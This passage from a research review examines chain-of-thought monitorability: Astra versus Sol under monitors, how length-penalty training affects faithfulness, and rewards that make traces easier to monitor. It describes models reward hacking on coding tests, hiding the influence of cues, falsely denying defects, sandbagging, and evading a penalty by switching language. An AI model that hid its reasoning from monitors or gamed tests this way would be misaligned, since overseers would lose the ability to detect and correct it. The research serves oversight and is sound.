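The full-context results matter most in practice because OpenAI's production monitoring also has access to both the trace and the actions. In these results, Astra scored significantly lower than Sol at most output lengths, including the longest. This gap doesn't rule out trace length as the explanation, because the curves match the models on all the text they generate, including actions and answers. At the same total output, Astra may still have written a shorter trace and used more of its tokens on actions. Comparing the models at equal trace length and equal total output could show whether trace length explains this gap too.

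### Narrow overlap and few positive cases

Confirmation Consent tests whether a model gets the user's approval before taking an action that requires it. Astra scored slightly higher than Sol at longer matched trace lengths, but OpenAI doesn't count this as an improvement, partly because the two models' ranges barely overlap.

As an invented example, suppose one model's effort settings produce traces averaging 100 to 900 tokens and another's produce traces averaging 800 to 4,000. The models can be compared at equal length only between 800 and 900 tokens, where the first is at its highest effort and the second at its lowest. The result may be accurate for those settings, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare at the settings people normally use.

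Small samples add to the uncertainty. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result if the test produced at least three positive cases, and an intervention result if at least 10% of questions showed a detectable effect. With only three positive cases, each missed case lowers the TPR by about 33 percentage points. In one action-only comparison at medium effort, Astra's lead on Confirmation Consent came mostly from two Sol cases that the monitor missed. The problem is worse for models that rarely misbehave, because they produce few cases for the monitor to catch.

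Some of the monitor's apparent mistakes were faults in the test. OpenAI reviewed the Confirmation Consent runs by hand and found that most of the misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Sometimes the two disagreed about which file operation needed approval. In other cases, the model relied on approval from a later message that the CoT-only monitor couldn't see. Neither problem is related to how openly the model reasons.

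Astra's small lead on Impossible Coding Tasks at longer lengths has a similar explanation. Sol had a lower true negative rate because some of its honest runs looked suspicious, for example when it tried a hack and then reverted it. A trace that records abandoned ideas gives the monitor more evidence but also more reasons for a false alarm. This is one reason to look at the true positive and true negative rates separately before concluding that longer traces are easier to monitor.

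### Empty traces

The comparison at short lengths leaves out empty traces, which makes sense for studying how informative Astra's text is. But a model that writes nothing in a quarter of cases is harder to monitor than one that always writes something, and leaving out the empty traces hides this difference.

In an invented example, a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of honest runs when it has a trace to read. It clears every run with an empty trace because it finds nothing suspicious. One model never leaves its trace empty, while another does so in a quarter of its honest runs and a quarter of its dishonest ones.

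| | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no empty traces | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Model with a quarter empty, all runs counted | 60% | 92.5% | 0.56 |
| Same model, empty traces dropped | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |

Dropping the empty traces raises the second model's TPR by 20 points. This makes the two models look identical, although the monitor misses twice as much misbehaviour with the second. Pan and Pan's formula for the error from discarding traces also gives 20 points, since the covariance between being caught and being kept (0.15) divided by the fraction of runs that remain (0.75) is 0.20.

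Dropping empty traces probably also changes which tasks remain, because a model is most likely to write nothing when the task is easy for it. Astra's remaining runs would then over-represent tasks it found hard, while Sol's would still include many easy ones. This could make Astra look better or worse, depending on whether hard tasks produce more revealing reasoning. Comparing only tasks on which both models wrote something would reduce this bias, but would still leave out every case in which Astra wrote nothing.

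When a CoT trace is empty, an overseer can monitor only the model's actions. OpenAI's tests suggest that this is often enough to catch highly destructive actions, which tend to be incriminating in themselves. It is much less effective at detecting sandbagging, because an honest mistake and a deliberate one can produce the same output.

### A gap that remains at equal length

Matching on length can also leave a large difference in place. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their traces, such as writing only in lowercase. Developers want this ability to be low, because an overseer has less reason to trust a trace that the model can shape at will. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that control over the trace falls quickly as models are given more time to think, so Astra's brevity alone could have raised its score. But among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra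 complied with 60.9% of instructions, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, which largely rules out length as the explanation for Astra's higher score. The pattern was the same across three datasets and eight types of instruction.

### Why Astra writes less

One likely reason for Astra's shorter traces is that it needs less written reasoning to do the same work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tested this for OpenAI by having the models answer competition mathematics problems immediately. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

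*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent estimate based on 37 benchmarks covering mathematics, puzzles, coding and other tasks, puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The range depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would perform on longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the data gave little indication of the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours on the short-answer benchmarks alone, and 19 minutes after adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and an assumed score of zero on each.

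The raw scores, which don't depend on that assumption, also show a large change. Without visible reasoning, accuracy rose from 39% for GPT-5.5 to 77% for Astra on competition mathematics, and from 64% to 89% on GPQA Diamond. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it rose from 1% to 55%. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, since Astra received a new instruction to answer immediately. Even so, a model that can solve this many of these problems without a trace has less need to write one. OpenAI cites a reduced "propensity and necessity" for putting reasoning into words in its explanation of Astra's lower monitorability.

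Astra also writes in a more compressed style than Sol, according to AISI. Its reasoning is generally understandable but contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. This complicates any comparison at equal token counts. If Astra fits more reasoning into each token, an equal score at 1,000 tokens would mean that the monitor picks up a smaller share of Astra's reasoning than of Sol's. Matching traces by the number of reasoning steps would address this, but would require dividing the compressed text into steps first.

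The causes lie in how OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could weaken monitoring: solving problems without a reasoning trace and controlling the trace's form. Models became better at solving problems without a trace with some changes in architecture and when the base model, the model before it learns to reason, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted unseen text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace's form. OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

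The study calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model might be able to answer without a trace and still write a full one. The results therefore offer a plausible reason for Astra's short traces, but they don't show how much of the difference from Sol each cause explains.

Work from outside OpenAI also supports the link with perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) shows that base models with lower perplexity tend to become models that can do more without a reasoning trace. This is a correlation across models, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, including size and training data, so lower perplexity may be the cause or may only accompany it.

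The effect of architecture is harder to judge. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a new technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The technique reportedly passes information through the same layers more than once, allowing more computation before each token. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but that statement doesn't cover their length. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a trace.

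Astra isn't an isolated case. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and found that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Whether the loss is "only" length

One way to read the comparison is that Astra's traces have lost little except length. Its longer traces are about as revealing as Sol's on several tests, so a developer who wants more to monitor could raise the effort setting. Shorter traces may also leave out only unneeded steps. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it, so they care about omissions only when these make the monitor's judgement worse.

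Astra's omissions make it harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra's shorter traces often leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. An overseer has to work with the traces Astra writes at the setting in use, including the empty ones, and at medium effort those traces support fewer correct judgements than Sol's. Comparing the models at equal trace length doesn't recover the missed cases, as with models A and B in the earlier invented example. For a company deciding whether to rely on CoT monitoring after switching from Sol to Astra, the shorter traces are the main drawback.

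The matched comparison is more useful for deciding how to address the gap between Astra and Sol. Where the gap closes at longer lengths, as on ShadeArena and Missing Evidence, higher effort seems to restore evidence that the monitor can use, but it also takes more computation and slows answers. This finding is experimental, since OpenAI changed the effort setting and reran the same tests. On Destructive Actions and Patient Opinion, Astra remains behind Sol even at higher effort, so improving those results would require traces that contain the real reasons for an answer, or a monitor that doesn't depend on such traces.

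## Training models to reason briefly: does shortening the trace hide its reasons?

*Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the training practices that could make models harder to monitor. Comparing Astra with Sol can't isolate that effect, because the two models differ in far more than trace length. A training experiment comes closer. Researchers train a copy of a model to write less, then give the original and the copy the same questions. Question difficulty, model size and original training are the same for both, so any difference in the results comes from the extra training.

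If a model trained to reason briefly discloses fewer of its reasons, the shorter trace isn't necessarily the cause, because training also changes much else about the model's behaviour. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compression often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages, and that the damage varied by method.

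Reinforcement learning can change response length even without a length penalty. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), Arora and Zanette included runs with the penalty set to zero. A 7-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 fell from 4,044 to 3,340 tokens, while a smaller model's average on GSM8K rose from 676 to 1,283. The best control is therefore a copy of the model that gets the same training without the penalty.

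### Three kinds of length pressure

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, reports the broadest of these experiments. They trained three open reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using three methods that reward brevity differently. In the formulas below, $y$ is a response, $|y|$ is its length, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise.

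ThinkPrune, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *ThinkPrune* (2025), cuts each response off at $L$ tokens and marks what is left:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(\text{clip}(y,L))].$$

A response that runs over the limit is usually cut off before its answer and scores zero. Shortening a response that already fits does not raise its score. When Hou and colleagues tightened the limit in three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response fell from 10,355 to 3,574 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a single limit of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on the model.

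L1, from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, puts a target length $b$ in the prompt and penalizes the model for missing it in either direction:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(y)]-\alpha\,\bigl|\,b-|y|\,\bigr|.$$

Aggarwal and Welleck set $\alpha$ to 0.0003, so every 1,000 tokens away from the target lowered the reward by 0.3. With a target of 512 tokens, a correct response of 4,000 tokens scores −0.05, while a wrong response of exactly 512 tokens scores 0. L1 can therefore lose accuracy to meet its length target. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the South Korean company Naver trained its reasoning model with L1's rewards.

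The group length penalty (GLP), which the developers of the Kimi models introduced, compares each response with others to the same problem:

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(y)]+\beta\,\ell,\qquad \lambda=0.5-\frac{|y|-n_{\min}}{n_{\max}-n_{\min}}.$$

Here $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The length term $\ell$ equals $\lambda$ for a correct response and the smaller of $\lambda$ and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short. Because each response is compared with the model's own current responses, the pressure to be shorter continues however short they become.

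Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Adding the ThinkPrune and GLP models gives 15 settings from nine trained models. They compared each setting with the original model, not with a copy trained without length pressure, so the mathematics training itself may have caused some of the changes. Differences between the methods are easier to interpret because the models shared the rest of the training setup.

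### Predicting a model's answers from its trace

To measure faithfulness, the study used normalized simulatability gain (NSG), a score that Mayne, Kang and colleagues introduced in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It rests on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has diabetes, and writes a trace.
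2. The researchers pick another real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A predictor model gets both cases and the answer to the original one, and predicts how the model under test will answer the new one.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with the trace as well.

If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the predictor's accuracy without and with the trace, then

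$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{cot}}-a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}.$$

The denominator is the largest gain in accuracy the predictor could make. A predictor that is right 90% of the time without the trace can gain at most 10 percentage points, so using the raw gain would make the traces of predictable models look uninformative. For the original Qwen3-8B, the trace raised the predictor's accuracy from 68.30% to 77.76%, which gives an NSG of 9.46/31.70, or 29.8%.

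Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and seven datasets. Six datasets involve predictions about people, such as whether an employee will leave, and the seventh involves choosing which group a self-driving car should spare. The models' explanations of their answers scored between 11% and 37%, and stronger reasoning settings brought only limited gains. This suggests that length is not the main influence on the score.

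Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the same datasets. NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, including all five for Qwen3-4B. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by around 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to about 21%. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without lowering the score. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

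### Less consistent answers

Most of the loss came from the answers, not the traces. If a model answers yes to a case 60% of the time and no otherwise, even a perfect explanation can't help a predictor be right more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each case and measured consistency, the share that matched the model's most common answer. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but at only 0.46 with the change in length.

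They also estimated how much of each drop in NSG was due to inconsistency. An ideal predictor that always guesses the most common answer sets an upper bound on NSG. For Qwen3-4B, GLP lowered this bound from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model's traces had achieved 51% of the bound, so at the same fraction, NSG would have fallen by 0.51 × 14.8 = 7.6 points. It actually fell by 9.5 points, so inconsistency accounts for 80% of the drop. The share was above half in eight of the 11 settings where NSG fell. The other three settings all used Qwen3-4B. In two of them, with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, inconsistency explained only about a quarter of the drop, and less informative traces presumably explain the rest.

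Olmo3-7B's answers about diabetes show that a trace can lose its value without changing much. The original model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. With L1 and a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose, about half for prediabetic glucose and a quarter for normal glucose. Its traces still gave glucose as the main risk factor, but NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. L1 can also have the opposite effect. On a bank marketing dataset, it made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its NSG by around 20 points.

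Length could still be the underlying cause if brief reasoning makes answers less consistent. The L1 models allow a test of this, because the length target in the prompt changes the trace length while the weights stay the same. The table gives average trace length on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, followed by consistency and NSG on the prediction tasks.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
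|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,595 / 90.9% / 29.8% | 2,221 / 89.1% / 32.7% | 3,162 / 91.9% / 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 588 / 91.3% / 29.6% | 671 / 87.9% / 29.0% | 1,763 / 91.5% / 38.5% |
| GLP | 382 / 90.9% / 33.1% | 490 / 84.9% / 23.0% | 590 / 88.8% / 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 235 / 89.4% / 30.6% | 399 / 88.0% / 24.6% | 783 / 84.7% / 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 276 / 89.3% / 26.4% | 608 / 87.1% / 24.3% | 824 / 84.4% / 21.3% |
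| L1, 3,000 tokens | 1,438 / 87.8% / 25.3% | 2,032 / 86.2% / 26.4% | 865 / 83.2% / 20.3% |

In all three models, consistency was slightly lower with a target of 3,000 tokens than with one of 512. At the longest target, the two Qwen models wrote about 90% as much on MMLU-Redux as they had before training, yet their NSG remained 4.6 and 6.0 points below the original. If short traces had caused the loss, longer ones should have undone most of it, so the cause seems to be a lasting change in the weights. Olmo3-7B adds little to this test because it largely ignored the target.

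Two training methods can differ substantially in their results at similar trace lengths. On MATH-500, Olmo3-7B averaged 1,467 tokens after GLP and 1,422 after L1 with the 3,000-token target. Its accuracy was 90% with GLP and 67% with L1, and its NSG on the prediction tasks was 29.7% with GLP and 20.3% with L1. Matching these two versions on length would leave most of the difference between them.

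The traces themselves also got worse for predicting the model's answer to a new case when that answer differs from the original one. Even before training, reading the trace lowered the predictors' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 points. For example, the original Olmo3-7B gave different answers for two patients who differed only in genetic risk, though it had dismissed genetic risk as unimportant in its trace for one of them. All three predictors that read this trace mispredicted the model's answer for the other patient. After training, accuracy in such cases fell by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. An overall average partly hides this loss, because most small changes to a case leave the answer the same.

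### Whether a monitor still detects the influence

Predicting a model's decisions requires a fairly complete account of what drives them, while detecting one outside influence may take only a sentence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with two kinds of cue and a monitor that read only the trace, and scored the results with g-mean².

The sycophancy test used the preference cues from the study by Gema, Rajani and colleagues. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. In the shortest traces, the models still began by summarizing the user's profile and connected it to the answer. In one, the model reasoned that because the user leaned left, he might want to stress the drawbacks of export controls.

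The other test added a misleading sentence to each of 150 medical exam questions. The sentence claimed either that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer or that doctors most often made that diagnosis. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for L1 with a 512-token target on all three base models. For Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

After training, the traces failed to disclose the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B's traces often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified the cue as ignored in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B's traces more often kept the cue but presented it as confirming a clinical argument, for instance by stating that colleagues had correctly identified the condition. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Under the monitor's instructions, these are failures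 to disclose, but a keyword search would have counted them as disclosures, so part of the measured drop in disclosure depends on that rule.

The medical cues also became more effective. The claim about colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's chance of giving the suggested answer by 21 percentage points before L1 training and by 31 points after training with the 512-token target. An overseer would therefore get more influenced answers and detect a smaller share of them, but g-mean² reflects only the poorer detection. The sycophancy cue's effect, however, changed by less than 3 points in most settings, and the larger changes were all decreases.

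### Compression relative to the model's usual length

Lewis-Lim and colleagues argue that monitorability depends more on how far training has compressed a model's traces, relative to those of the original model, than on the number of tokens, even though a short trace has less room to mention a cue. On the medical questions, Olmo3-7B with L1 and a 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

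On MMLU-Redux, Olmo3-7B wrote more tokens than Qwen3-8B after training in this setting, but its reasoning had shrunk more relative to its original length. Olmo3-7B went from an average of 3,162 tokens to 783 (25% of the original), and Qwen3-8B went from 1,595 to 588 (37%). Across all settings, this relative compression correlated with the loss of monitorability on the medical questions at 0.68.

The evidence for relative over absolute length is weaker than that correlation suggests. For any one base model, relative length is absolute length divided by a constant, so only comparisons between the three base models can distinguish the two. The figures of 0.49 and 0.83 are final scores, not drops from the scores before training, and may partly reflect how monitorable the two models were to begin with. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report no corresponding correlation for absolute length.

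The training method may also matter. GLP shortened Olmo3-7B's traces on MMLU-Redux to 590 tokens, a greater reduction than L1's, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues name only the 512-token L1 setting as an exception to the generally small losses. Relative compression therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless trace lengths on the medical questions were very different. The 512-token setting also reduced the Qwen models' accuracy the most. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 dropped from 89% to 69%, while with GLP it was 90%.

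Still, shortening itself seems to remove evidence from the traces. The three L1 settings for Qwen3-4B share the same weights, and monitorability on the medical questions fell as the target got shorter. With the 3,000-token target, traces were close to their original length and the loss was small. But NSG in the same model stayed well below its original level at every target. Asking for longer traces can therefore help a monitor detect the cue again without making the model's decisions easier to predict.

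If relative compression matters, matching different models on length is not enough to make a comparison fair. Suppose one model normally writes 1,600 tokens on a set of questions and another writes 3,200, and training shortens both to 800. Their traces are now equally long, but the first model's are half their usual length and the second's are a quarter. If the second model is harder to monitor, the reason may be that training compressed its traces more, not that it generally reveals less per token.

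A developer can check for this by reporting each model's token count, both on its own and as a share of the model's count on the same questions before the length pressure. This requires a version of the model from before that pressure. Sol's trace length is a poor substitute for that of an earlier Astra, because Sol is a different model and may need more text for the same task.

### Why the studies disagree

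Earlier studies of length penalties reported less faithfulness, more faithfulness and no consistent change. The sharpest disagreement concerns the same trained models. Arora and Zanette had penalized only correct responses, with the reward

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}(y)]\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response exceeds the average length of correct responses to the same question, and $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha$ below 1, a long correct response always scores higher than a wrong one. They reported that the penalty lowered faithfulness on the hint test, which they scored by searching the trace for words such as "Stanford" and "professor".

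A 2026 replication rescored those models with a language-model judge that counted a trace as faithful only if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. When the replication instead counted any mention of the hint, its results matched the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model version. Changing the metric was enough to reverse the conclusion. Young's classifiers had also disagreed most over traces that mention the professor without crediting the suggestion. Compression may mainly remove such passing mentions.

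The replication also trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model with the same type of penalty, and compared them with copies trained without it. Faithfulness on hinted MMLU questions rose with both the strength of the penalty and the amount of training. Chen and colleagues had found that faithful traces tended to be shorter, so a model might show the same rise just by producing its shorter traces more often.

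To test this, the replication split the change in faithfulness the same way as in the comparison of models A and B. It averaged the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness at each length, weighted by how often the penalized model wrote traces of that length. With the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained when length was held fixed. In traces of the same length, the penalized model was more likely than the original to credit the hint.

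That figure has two problems. After compression, a trace of a given length probably belongs to a harder question than before. Each model's score also covers only the questions on which the hint changed its answer, and training can change which questions those are. Comparing the models on the same questions would help with both problems. A follow-up test in the replication held the text fixed by showing both models the original model's traces and asking whether the hint had mattered. The penalized model was more likely to answer yes, so training had changed its answers about the hint as well as its traces.

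These results can be reconciled with the fall in monitorability that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found on medical questions. The replication's most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as much as the original. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, GLP reduced Qwen3-4B's output on MATH-500 to a similar 16% without a large loss of monitorability. L1 with a 512-token target reduced it to 8%, and accuracy fell to a level that suggests L1 had cut reasoning the model needed. Faithfulness in the replication peaked at an intermediate trace length and was lower for the very shortest traces, so heavier compression might have lowered it in the replication too.

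Protecting correct answers may also limit the damage. Neither GLP nor Arora and Zanette's penalty rewards a wrong answer for being short. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a more cautious penalty, which applies only when all the sampled responses to a question are correct. L1 has no such safeguard. No study has yet compared these rewards at equal compression on the same hint test, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

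*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that some models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words and the count came out low. To the extent that this happened, the penalty changed the language of the trace more than its length, so the null result is weak evidence about how shortening affects monitorability.

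In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed it in toy tasks that penalized traces above a fixed length. This shows that a penalty can reduce monitorability, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. The mathematics problems in the other experiments contained no hints or user preferences, so the training never rewarded a model for leaving one out. A harsher test would penalize length on tasks where the reasons a monitor needs take up much of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered testing their models on long tasks with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete those tasks reliably enough.

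The result changes again when the metric measures text written after the model has settled on its answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to flag traces dominated by such text. On 131 programming problems, a penalty on every character made traces 8% shorter, but the flagged share rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the penalty removed redundant text first. When Parekh and Goyal withheld the reward from flagged traces, the share fell to 7.6%, though traces became only 4% shorter.

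Training for brevity can also produce shortcuts that none of these scores would detect. In the replication, the penalized Qwen3-4B's accuracy at counting spelling mistakes in a long text fell from 94% to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph, while the original model checked word by word. An overseer could see that shortcut in the trace. In a coding test that required moving one function and returning the complete program, a more heavily penalized version often left out the code after the part it changed. A language-model judge found no sign in the traces of the decision to leave that code out.

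## Training models to be easier to monitor, with length as the rival explanation

Training can also be designed to make traces more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a reward for this, and in its coding experiment the monitor caught far more misbehaviour after training than before. But the average trace also grew from 53 to 237 tokens. Monitorability tends to rise with length, so the rival explanation for the improvement is that training merely made the model write more.

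### A reward for traces that predict the output

The reward measures how much a trace helps to predict the output that follows it. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for the $i$-th pair compares the probability of the output $o_i$ after its own trace with its average probability after all $n$ traces:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right].$$

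Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model itself assigns, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens.

In an invented example, a model writes four traces, and one of the outputs is a single token. That token has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. Its average probability across the four traces is 0.275, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the token had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would make it no easier to predict than the others do.

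Averaged over many prompts, the reward estimates the conditional mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) introduced this estimator and divided by output length so that the model would not gain by writing long outputs. The formula does not penalize long traces, and a longer trace has more room for details that distinguish its output from the others.

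Some of those details may be useless to a monitor. For a monitor that looks for some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, Anwar and colleagues show that the mutual information $I$ for a given prompt splits into two terms:

$$I(\text{trace};\text{output})=I(\text{trace};\text{property})+I(\text{trace};\text{output}\mid\text{property}).$$

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. A trace that lists a program's variable names adds to the second. Training could therefore raise the reward and lengthen the traces without making cheating any easier to detect, so evidence that the method works has to come from a monitor's actual results.

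The full method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* caps this reward for the most informative traces in each group, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. It also penalizes changes in the outputs that follow a given trace, so that the model can't easily develop a private code.

### Rewarding length alone

The coding experiment used basic Python problems, with two tests shown in the prompt and a third held out. A program that passed the tests shown but failed the full set counted as a hack. Most of the starting model's attempts were hacks, and a monitor that read only the traces rarely detected them.

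To test the rival explanation, the researchers trained a control group from the same starting model, rewarding it 0.01 for every token in the trace and nothing for informativeness. They then chose the control versions whose average trace length was closest to that of the full method.

| | Starting model | Length reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trace (tokens) | 53 | 233 | 237 |
| Hacks that the monitor flagged (recall) | 1.4% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
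| Other programs that it wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Attempts that were hacks | 86.3% | 64.4% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that passed every test | 11.2% | 26.5% | 48.6% |

Making traces more than four times as long added 2.5 percentage points to recall, while the full method added 36. The control group padded its traces partly by copying the finished program into them, which let the monitor read the code itself. In a longer run with the length reward, this copying accounted for almost all of the monitor's detections. The full method also led to copying, in about a third of traces, but deleting the copies lowered recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%.

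Because the researchers assigned the rewards, this comparison doesn't depend on which problems draw long traces. However, it tests only the kind of length that a per-token reward produces, and a model can earn that reward most easily by repeating itself. A model that wrote 237 tokens of real reasoning for some other reason might well be easier to monitor. The control group also trained without the penalty on changed outputs, so the two groups differed in more than the reward for informativeness.

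The result shows that added length alone doesn't produce the gain. Two other experiments suggest that the method doesn't need longer traces either. One involved a customer-support model that often denied product defects. The full method left its average trace almost unchanged, at 122 tokens compared with 124, but raised the share of false denials that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%. The length reward tripled the average trace to 374 tokens, but the monitor still caught only 38.8% of false denials. The 374-token average excludes 216 of the 800 runs, which never finished or went past 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

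The other experiment used three sets of harmful requests. The monitor read the beginning of a trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe. On one set, HarmBench, the full method shortened the average trace from 482 to 429 tokens and raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) from 63.8% to 74.6%. With the length reward, balanced accuracy fell to 58.6%. That fall is weak evidence about the effect of length, because traces were limited to 500 tokens and could grow only from 482 to 499. The full method's improvement with shorter traces is much better evidence that greater length does not explain its gain.

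### Comparing traces in a shared range of lengths

In another comparison of models before and after training, the researchers used only traces within the same range of lengths. For every test except the Python problems, they took the middle half of each model's trace lengths and used the range where the two overlapped. The trained model was easier to monitor than the starting model in all six comparisons.

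| Test | Length range (tokens) | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | 61–150 | Recall on hacks | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Customer support | 97–128 | Recall on false denials | 32.7% | 64.7% |
| GPQA | 202–442 | Judge's score (0–4) | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| HarmBench | 120–369 | Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 72.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 129–378 | Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 73.7% |
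| SORRY-Bench | 127–381 | Balanced accuracy | 63.3% | 70.2% |

The customer-support figures come from a version of the method without the cap on informative traces, and only 34 false denials remained in the range after training. In the last three rows, length refers to the part of the trace that the monitor read.

Traces matched on length may come from different kinds of question. On the Python problems, 61 to 150 tokens is long for the starting model and short for the trained one, so the starting model's traces in this range probably come from harder problems. The trained model also hacks much less often, and its remaining hacks might be of a kind that is easier to spot.

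Another check addresses both concerns, though it doesn't hold length constant. On problems where both models produced hacks, recall rose from under 2% before training to 37.8% after. These problems supplied 1,013 of the trained model's 1,023 hacks, so it can't have improved its score by hacking only on a few convenient problems. Recall after training was 42.4% on the starting model's usual type of hack, which was to check for a test's exact input and return the expected answer.

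No single comparison holds both the problem and the length constant. But the monitor caught only about 2% of the starting model's hacks in each of these subsets, so a different mix of problems seems unlikely to explain a catch rate of 32%.

The GPQA result is less secure because part of the improvement may come from longer traces. The gap shrinks from 0.18 points over all traces to 0.10 in the shared length range. Even within that range, one trace can be twice as long as another, so the trained model's traces may still be longer on average.

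### Restoring what compression removed

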